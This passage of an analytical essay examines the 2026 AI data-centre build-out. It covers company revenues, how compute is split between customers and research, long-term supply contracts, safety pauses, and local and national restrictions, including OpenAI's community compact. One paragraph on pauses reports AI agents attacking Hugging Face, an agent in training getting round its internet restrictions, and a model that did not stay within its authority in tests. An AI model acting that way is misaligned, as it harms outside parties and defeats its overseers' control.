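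Negative cash flow does not show that expansion has become an end, because directors might give up profit this year if they expected much larger profits later. Investors seem unsure about those later profits. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day in late October, after reporting quarterly results.

Customers are paying. Business Standard reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue was $30.7 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and that Amazon's cloud sales rose 39 per cent to $46 billion. Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's Gemini has a billion users. Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) a minute, four times as many as a year before. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025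 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that compute produces revenue. She reports that the company's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Revenue was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year, but this doesn't establish whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. Friar also writes that revenue "funds the next wave of compute", and a company that spends in proportion to its income will show the same pattern whether or not customers wanted more compute.

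Revenue shows what buyers thought AI was worth, or hoped it would be. Results are harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise over that year, although the gains may have grown at the companies that do benefit.

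AI sells best in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, published in September 2026, reports a finding by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. On those figures, each release took up to about 2.2 times as much activity as before. Measuring AI's benefits by the amount of code written would therefore greatly overstate how much reached users. The gains may come later, however, and a program can improve without attracting more downloads.

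These studies also miss benefits that nobody sells. Friar mentions students stuck on homework late at night and people trying to understand their symptoms before they see a doctor. If ChatGPT helps them, they benefit immediately, but McKinsey's figures will hardly reflect it. ChatGPT may also mislead some of them, which the figures won't show either.

The gain test gives a mixed result here. Altman's tenfold annual fall in cost means that customers have received a good part of the improvement, unlike the townspeople, whose welfare stayed at 16 however good the turbines became. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) presents the company's argument that greater efficiency makes more uses worthwhile, so consumption grows. That growth is compatible with caring about welfare, since the welfare board in the example also built more when the technology improved. But people who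 live near the data centres are also affected, and they may see little of the gain.

### How much computing goes into more AI

Companies can use a data centre to answer people's questions or to train the next model. If they used most of their capacity to build better AI, and that AI attracted money for more capacity, the system's output would mostly go towards its own growth.

Anthropic's prospectus allows the best estimate so far of how an AI company divides its compute. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and does not publish the allocation, so Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* derives it from the company's costs.

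| Use of Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

So about two-thirds of the money, and about seven-tenths of the increase, went into research and internal use. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated a similar split for OpenAI in 2024, with about $5 billion of a $7 billion bill going to research and training. Neither figure represents the whole build-out, because Amazon and Google also rent their machines to thousands of businesses that train no large models. Some of Anthropic's internal use is also presumably ordinary office work.

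Anthropic also reports that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could have given customers more and the researchers less. Its choice not to do so resembles that of the company planners who look for the next site whenever better technology gives them some slack.

Putting a high share of resources into research can also be a sensible way to serve people. Suppose a farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain, and each sack he sows yields two the next year. If he eats half of every harvest, he eats 50 sacks every year. If he eats only a third and sows the rest, he eats about 33 sacks in the first year, 44 in the second, 59 in the third and 79 in the fourth, and by then he has eaten more in total than if he had eaten half. We would therefore expect a high share for research from someone who is patient and wants to serve people. We would have more reason to worry if the return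 on research fell and the share stayed as high, or if the share kept rising and people never benefited much.

The share Anthropic devoted to research rose while its financial returns were strong, so nobody has yet seen what it would do if returns were poor. Its revenue for each dollar spent on compute went from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Competition may explain why such a high share of compute goes to research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the company's core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company in that position would put most of its compute into research even if its directors would rather spend it on customers. The high share for research therefore fits Marx's mill owner,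 who reinvests to survive, at least as well as it fits the patient farmer, who waits for a harvest.

### Winner's patterns in the AI industry

The build-out contains several things that resemble Winner's examples of managers protecting a system's growth.

Tom's Hardware puts the total of Anthropic's named supply deals at $782–807 billion. The largest is an equipment lease from Broadcom for about $161.2 billion, which Anthropic cannot get out of except on default. Anthropic also owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, regardless of how much capacity it uses. Spread evenly over their terms, the five biggest deals would cost about $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that such totals mix firm obligations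 with conditional ones. It also cites a Reuters report that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

The ordinary explanation is that data centres take years to build, and their owners won't start without a tenant. Friar says that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears, so that it doesn't lock in "more of the future than the market has earned". The contracts also differ from those Galbraith described, which protected large firms from the market. Anthropic is the buyer here and will be in serious trouble if demand falls. Google and Amazon are better protected. They own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell Claude to their own customers.

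The contracts could later become a motive to sell AI, because a company that owes $103 billion a year needs customers to spend at least that much, whether or not they have found enough good uses for it. Hughes describes a similar motive at IG Farben, except that IG Farben had built its plant before it looked for a buyer.

AI companies are already looking for uses for their technology. In *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026), Friar says that most organisations have barely begun to use what AI can do, and she made closing that gap OpenAI's priority for 2026. Winner would have noticed that the capability came first and the company now wants people to find a purpose for it. But nearly every general technology has gone through such a stage. Factory owners had reason to want electric motors, even though it took them decades to rearrange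 their machines to take advantage of them.

A better sign is whether customers are waiting or have to be persuaded. Anthropic and Google both report more demand than they can meet, and Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. NASA had no customers waiting for its short-runway aircraft. Google's search page is less reassuring, because people get an AI summary whether or not they asked for one. Business Standard reports that users who saw a summary clicked on a link in only 8 per cent of visits, perhaps because the summary had answered their question. Google counts the summary's tokens whether or not it did, so the fourfold rise in tokens is a poor measure of how much people wanted the output.

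Friar seems to see the problem with such measures. Estrada (2026) describes a scorecard in which Friar tells finance directors to judge AI by the work it completes instead of by subscriptions or active users. Completed work is a better measure than tokens, but someone must still ask whether the work was worth doing, and OpenAI has no particular reason to raise that question with a customer.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict state rules for AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. This spending is hard to interpret because each side can say it was defending good policy, and OpenAI (2026) ties its public policy agenda to its mission. Lobbying alone does not fit Winner's pattern, which requires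 regulators to end up serving the companies they supervise. The two sides are also spending against each other, which is some evidence that neither yet controls the outcome.

The appeal to China recalls Winner's military planners and their "gaps". In a September 2025 infrastructure paper, OpenAI (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap" because China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity.

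The figure is correct, and a government may reasonably care who leads in a technology with military uses. But more than four-fifths of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less than their rated output over a year, and China built it for factories, homes and cars as well as for AI. The comparison shows that China can build power stations quickly, but not how many data centres Americans need. OpenAI could make the same argument for a build-out of any size.

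### Pauses and promises to pause

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change replaced a firm constraint with something more like the condition on Nozick's borrowed tool, which the borrower may violate if the gain is large enough.

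Anthropic had a respectable reason for the change. A developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, as in the race model, and people would be no safer. Still, the companies would find it hardest to pause when the race is closest, which is also when they are most likely to skimp on precautions.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman agreed to match that. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In the two-developer example, Ash would take this position if it preferred mutual restraint but did not trust Birch.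 A developer that wanted to keep building and expected no agreement would take it too. The two would act differently only if a binding agreement were on offer.

OpenAI has paused work several times. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

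The companies spent money and lost time on these decisions in a close race, so the decisions are good evidence that safety is a real constraint on what they do, but weaker evidence that welfare is their objective. A company that cared only about growth would also stop an agent that was breaking into other people's computers, to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. In each case, the company already had a model or a training run under way and checked whether it could go ahead safely. Nobody has reported one of these companies dropping a safe and profitable project because it would do people little good, though outsiders would seldom hear of such a decision.

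The pauses applied to training, testing and release, not construction. Between July and October, the four largest builders lowered the upper end of their combined spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion, out of about $740 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to Microsoft, whose outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The extinction warning looks odd because securities law requires a company to describe its dangers as hazards for shareholders, but a company that left it out would be easier to criticise.

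The first opportunity to scale back cheaply comes in early 2027. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March. If the returns on research fell and Anthropic gave notice, that would be fair evidence that it bases its spending on its forecasts. We would learn very little if it kept the chips while customers were still waiting for capacity. Cancelling might not shrink the build-out either, because SpaceXAI could rent the chips to a rival.

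## Where residents' welfare limits AI data centres

An AI company has to please its customers, but the people who live beside its data centres may buy nothing from it. They depend on laws, permits and votes to make the company consider their welfare. Several American and European governments tightened these controls in 2026, and American voters added more in November. Most of the new rules limit the harm a data centre may do, and a few also address what its computing is for.

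### What a data centre costs and brings to the people nearby

Electricity bills are among the most common complaints. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that when an organiser knocked on doors in northern Florida, people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

A data centre can sometimes lower residents' electricity bills. Suppose the town's electricity company spends $100 million a year on plant and wires and sells 1,000 million kilowatt-hours. It has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover plant and wires, plus, say, 5 cents for fuel. If a data centre buys another 500 million kilowatt-hours and the company has capacity to spare, the $100 million is spread over more sales and the price falls from 15 cents to about 11.7 cents. If the company has to build new plant, the price falls only if that plant costs less than $50 million a year.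 If it costs $80 million a year, the price rises to 17 cents.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024. Average electricity prices, after inflation, tended to fall where demand had grown most and to rise where it had shrunk. This is good evidence that growth need not raise prices, but it comes from years when many grids had spare capacity. The average price can also fall without any household paying less. If households pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centres pay 8, the average falls as data centres use more.

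The strongest evidence on the other side comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the later auction's cost without data centres and attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 per cent, to them. Some of that demand was only a forecast, so customers were partly paying for data centres that did not yet exist.

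A data centre can raise other people's bills in such a market even if it pays its own bill in full. Suppose households buy 100 units of capacity at $5 each. A data centre then buys 10 units, and the auction price rises to $6. The data centre pays $60, but the households now pay $600 instead of $500, and that $100 increase is more than the data centre's whole bill.

Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's audit commission studied them in 2024 and found that they were paying their share of current electricity costs. It also projected that a typical household could be paying $14 to $37 a month more for electricity by 2040, before inflation, because the state would need so many new power stations and lines.

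The same study estimated that a typical large data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. Tax revenue can be a much bigger benefit. In five localities where the industry was well established, data centres supplied from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue. But Virginia gave up $928 million in sales tax in one year through its exemption for data centres, so taxpayers elsewhere in the state fund part of what a county gains. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes President Trump's warning that communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor". The Virginia figures give this warning some support on tax but very little on jobs.

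The Virginian commission found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more. Lawrence Berkeley researchers estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed about twelve times as much. Closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, reduces consumption at the site but generally takes more electricity, so power stations may use more water, offsetting some of the saving.

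Air pollution has mattered most where companies generate their own power. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines beside its data centre. Opponents counted as many as 35, and the county approved permits for 15 in July 2025. Black-led groups there objected to the lack of public oversight as well as the pollution, so cleaner turbines would address only some of their objections. According to Mother Jones, data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and activists want both protection from the fumes and a meaningful say in whether companies build there at all.

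### The restrictions of 2026

New York was the first American state to impose a general pause. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) describes a one-year moratorium while officials write environmental standards. The National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* notes that the order has no fixed end date and lasts until officials finish the standards. By May, developers had applied to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres in the state.

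The pause does not affect local permits or applications that the department had accepted as complete before 14 July. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, but Hochul had not signed it. In her press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, she promises to lift the moratorium once the standards are ready. Projects that meet them can then go ahead.

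Texas paused grid approvals on 3 August pending a state audit. An order in Pennsylvania made projects depend on local approval, and voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, banned data centres.

In the elections of 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). At least six localities banned construction outright, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), whose headline overstates the result. Two of these were the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, where 76 and 77 per cent of voters supported the bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A more common measure, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on power demand, typically 25 megawatts.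 Other measures imposed pauses of about 180 days or required public approval of large projects.

One Kansas measure bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, roughly as much as 330 households. It lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

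Technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group cited by Mother Jones. Because the ratio comes from a campaign group, it may be too high. Winner expected the managers of large systems to be able to shape the public's goals for those systems, but in these towns the companies failed to persuade most voters.

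The incoming governors of Texas and Georgia may add to the restrictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, supports a moratorium on new construction, tighter rules on water and power, and an end to tax breaks. Georgia's governor-elect also campaigned for tighter oversight, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*.

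European governments have relied more on restricting access to the grid. Data centres used about 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. Since December 2025, the Irish regulator has required new data centres to provide generation or storage that can cover their demand, and eventually to match at least 80 per cent of their yearly use with new Irish renewable power. A Danish law puts data centres last in line for grid connections.

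Norway announced a licensing scheme on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Norway reins in data centre industry amid AI boom* (2026) reports that the grid operator had received applications for 26,000 megawatts of new capacity in 2026, roughly what the whole country uses at its winter peak. Three-quarters of the requested capacity was for data centres, though developers often apply in several places for one project and would probably not have built all of it. The grid operator stopped reserving connections for new data centres until the scheme is ready.

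The digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said the aim was to "ensure that we get the data centres we actually need". The scheme will favour data centres that serve defence, the police, health care and other critical services such as mobile networks and banking. It will restrict the land and electricity available to global cloud companies and cryptocurrency firms.

### OpenAI's community compact

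OpenAI published its own commitments on 5 November, two days after the American vote. Its *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* argues that more computing capacity will lower the cost of AI and make it available to more people, and that host communities should have a clear say. Bass (2026), in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, reports that the company said it had planned the announcement before the results came in.

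The compact covers future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. The company promises to pay the full cost of their electricity and the infrastructure they need, and to provide financial guarantees in case it cancels a project after a utility has started building for it. It will publish each site's water and power use, commission independent noise studies and report on local hiring. It will also stop asking officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, except to protect information such as security details and trade secrets.

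These promises answer several complaints. The guarantees protect households from paying for a power line to a site where no data centre gets built, and residents can hardly object to a plan that their officials may not discuss. But the promises cover future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, and many of its data centres involve partners. They may not help residents near projects like the one with Oracle in Saline, Michigan, which has drawn complaints about the grid and water supply.

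The planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, shows what the approach offers. OpenAI says in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* that it is contracting for 3.2 gigawatts and that the project will not raise residents' rates. InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026) that the utility may cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. A cut of that size, nearly a third of the total, could save the utility from building power plants that would run only a few days a year.

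Residents of Effingham also helped shape a $4.8 million grant for free school meals for the county's 14,000 pupils. This is about $340 a pupil, or $1,500 for each megawatt of the campus. New York's draft guidance for local governments suggests a contribution of $1 million per megawatt, according to The National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). At that rate, the 3.2-gigawatt campus would pay $3.2 billion. The gap is large, though the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because the meals are only one of its contributions and New York's figure is a suggested starting point for negotiations.

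Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* quotes OpenAI's promise to give residents a say "while plans can still change". If residents could change the size of a campus, their welfare would help to guide the plan, which is what Simon meant by a goal-like constraint. In the examples OpenAI gives, residents have a narrower influence. Families in Pike County, Ohio, made childcare a priority, and OpenAI and its partner SB Energy committed $6 million to it. The families influenced how the companies spent money on the community, which is different from deciding how much the companies would build.

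Hindustan Times' *OpenAI pledges to pay full power costs for data centres* reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wants to set a minimum standard for the industry. OpenAI also asked legislators to turn the commitments into law. A law would bind less scrupulous rivals, which is a respectable reason for wanting one. It would also suit OpenAI, which has already agreed to meet the standard and would prefer it to a ban.

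### Limits on harm and licences by purpose

A minimum standard works like the floor in the worked example, where a board could build as much as it liked as long as welfare stayed at 16. In an August letter to Texas, Ruddarraju (2026), OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, lists similar conditions: AI infrastructure should pay its own way, support a reliable grid, use water responsibly and protect its neighbours. A data centre could meet all of these conditions even if it produced only unwanted advertisements.

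Licensing by purpose requires applicants to show what the computing is for. Officials can refuse even a quiet, clean data centre if they decide the country has better uses for the electricity.

| Measure | What it requires | Does the use of the computing matter? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's order | Wait for environmental standards, then meet them | Only for exemptions during the pause |
| Texas's pause | Wait for a state audit | No |
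| Pennsylvania's order | Win local approval | Only if local officials ask |
| Midwestern caps | Stay below a limit, typically 25 megawatts | No |
| Outright local bans | Build somewhere else | No |
| Ireland's connection rules | Provide backup power and new renewables | No |
| OpenAI's compact | Pay the full cost of power and disclose local effects | No |
| Denmark's grid law | Wait behind other kinds of user | Partly, because it ranks data centres as a class |
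| Norway's licensing plan | Serve a need the state recognises | Yes |

New York's order has a small element of licensing by purpose. The National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists exemptions for data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A hospital group could therefore build a 60-megawatt centre during the pause while a cloud company had to wait. But the exemptions apply only to the pause. Once the state lifts it, the cloud company will have to meet the new standards, but it will not have to show that anybody needs its computing.

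The floor test, which asks whether residents are getting only the minimum that the rules require, is hard to apply yet because most of the new limits haven't affected a finished building, but there are signs of what to expect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest sites face delays. A developer could split a gigawatt across forty 25-megawatt sites, each within a typical Midwestern cap. Forty small sites might well be easier to live beside than one enormous one, but the region would still have to supply the full gigawatt.

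The measures differ more clearly on the gain test. Suppose that better chips do twice as much computing per megawatt. Under a 25-megawatt cap, the company does twice the computing, while its neighbours have the same noise and the same load on the grid. A town that negotiated $1 million per megawatt still gets $25 million. Neither arrangement gives residents any of the gain, though a payment tied to the company's revenue might. Under Norway's plan, hospitals and emergency services that needed a fixed amount of computing would need half as much power for it, and the licensing authority could leave the power saved to households and factories.

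The authority could also license more data centres. It gains the power to put public need first, but it might not use that power well. Officials have to guess which uses will matter, and those who favour banks and the police over unfamiliar firms may reject a use more valuable than any they approve.

Computing is also easy to redirect. A company might get a licence to serve hospitals and later rent half its machines to a games studio, so the authority would have to keep checking. Even an honest licensee can free capacity elsewhere. If a hospital moves its records from a general cloud company to a licensed data centre, the cloud company could use the freed capacity for another customer, such as one generating advertisements. Norway can control which new buildings get electricity much more easily than it can control how computers are used worldwide.

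### The interests of people who live elsewhere

Local limits can protect a few people while depriving many others of benefits that are larger in total. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 10,000 residents $100 a year in noise and higher bills, or $1 million altogether. It would benefit two million people elsewhere by $1 each, or $2 million. The residents would vote against it, and hardly any of the two million would notice the vote. If every town decided this way, people would lose many services worth more than they cost.

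The usual remedy is compensation. The company could charge its users enough to pay the residents $1.5 million, which would leave both groups $500,000 better off. New York's suggested contribution is meant to do something similar. But a company has little reason to offer $1.5 million to residents who cannot refuse, so a fair bargain may depend on their power to block the project. Residents can also misuse this power by holding out for $3 million and end up with nothing.

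A total can still hide one family's loss, as it did with the house on the site of the next power plant. If fumes make a child ill, cheaper electricity for the rest of the town does not compensate her. Some limits on pollution should therefore hold even when a majority would vote for the project or the company has offered everyone money.

There is also a good case for meeting demand by building more power stations and lines. AI companies report that customers are waiting for computing capacity, and students who use free chatbots gain if computing becomes cheaper. On a grid with spare capacity, neighbours may gain too, because the data centre helps pay for wires they already need. OpenAI wants Congress to speed up new transmission lines and restore tax incentives for clean power, and both could help people who never use its products. A moratorium may delay these benefits as well as the harm.

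The argument depends on how cheaply and quickly the power company can build. If a data centre opens three years before the plant meant to supply it, its neighbours pay the higher price in the meantime. Residents also have reason to ask for guarantees, because the distant benefits are partly forecasts, often made by the company that wants to build, while the noise and the bills start as soon as the machines are running.

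Restrictions can also move a data centre to a community with less power to refuse it, which would be a serious objection if only rich suburbs imposed them. But in Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80 per cent of voters chose to restrict data centres. A ballot gives such a community some of the influence it lacks in private negotiations, though a poor county that needs tax revenue may still accept terms that a richer one would reject.

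### Whether refusals can stop the build-out

Ellul thought that political interference with technique for non-technical reasons had either a negative effect or none. In November, voters in Urbana and Hubbard rejected a technology that companies were eager to build, despite heavy spending by its supporters and a president who urged them to accept it. These votes are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that people cannot stop technology.

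The effect on total capacity has so far been much smaller. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring into operation by 2027. Bass cites a higher estimate from the research group Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Both figures may be right, because "disrupted" can cover anything from a late hearing to a cancellation, and opponents can disrupt a project without obtaining a ban.

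Neither figure shows whether refusals reduce construction or only move it. A developer who loses a vote in one Ohio town can try the next, and existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to build. According to the National Law Review, owners who already have approvals and power are likely to face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Restrictions could therefore enrich some of the companies that opposed them. Higher rents would also give developers more reason to look for a town that will approve their projects.

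National rules are harder to avoid than local ones, because a developer that moves elsewhere in Norway still faces the same grid operator. It can still go to another country, and nobody knows yet how much of the 19,500 megawatts would move abroad. If worldwide construction fell short of the companies' plans because of permits, rather than late chips or a lack of money, that would be evidence that governments had slowed the build-out as a whole. The American votes show that an individual town can refuse a data centre, though doing so means giving up tax revenue.
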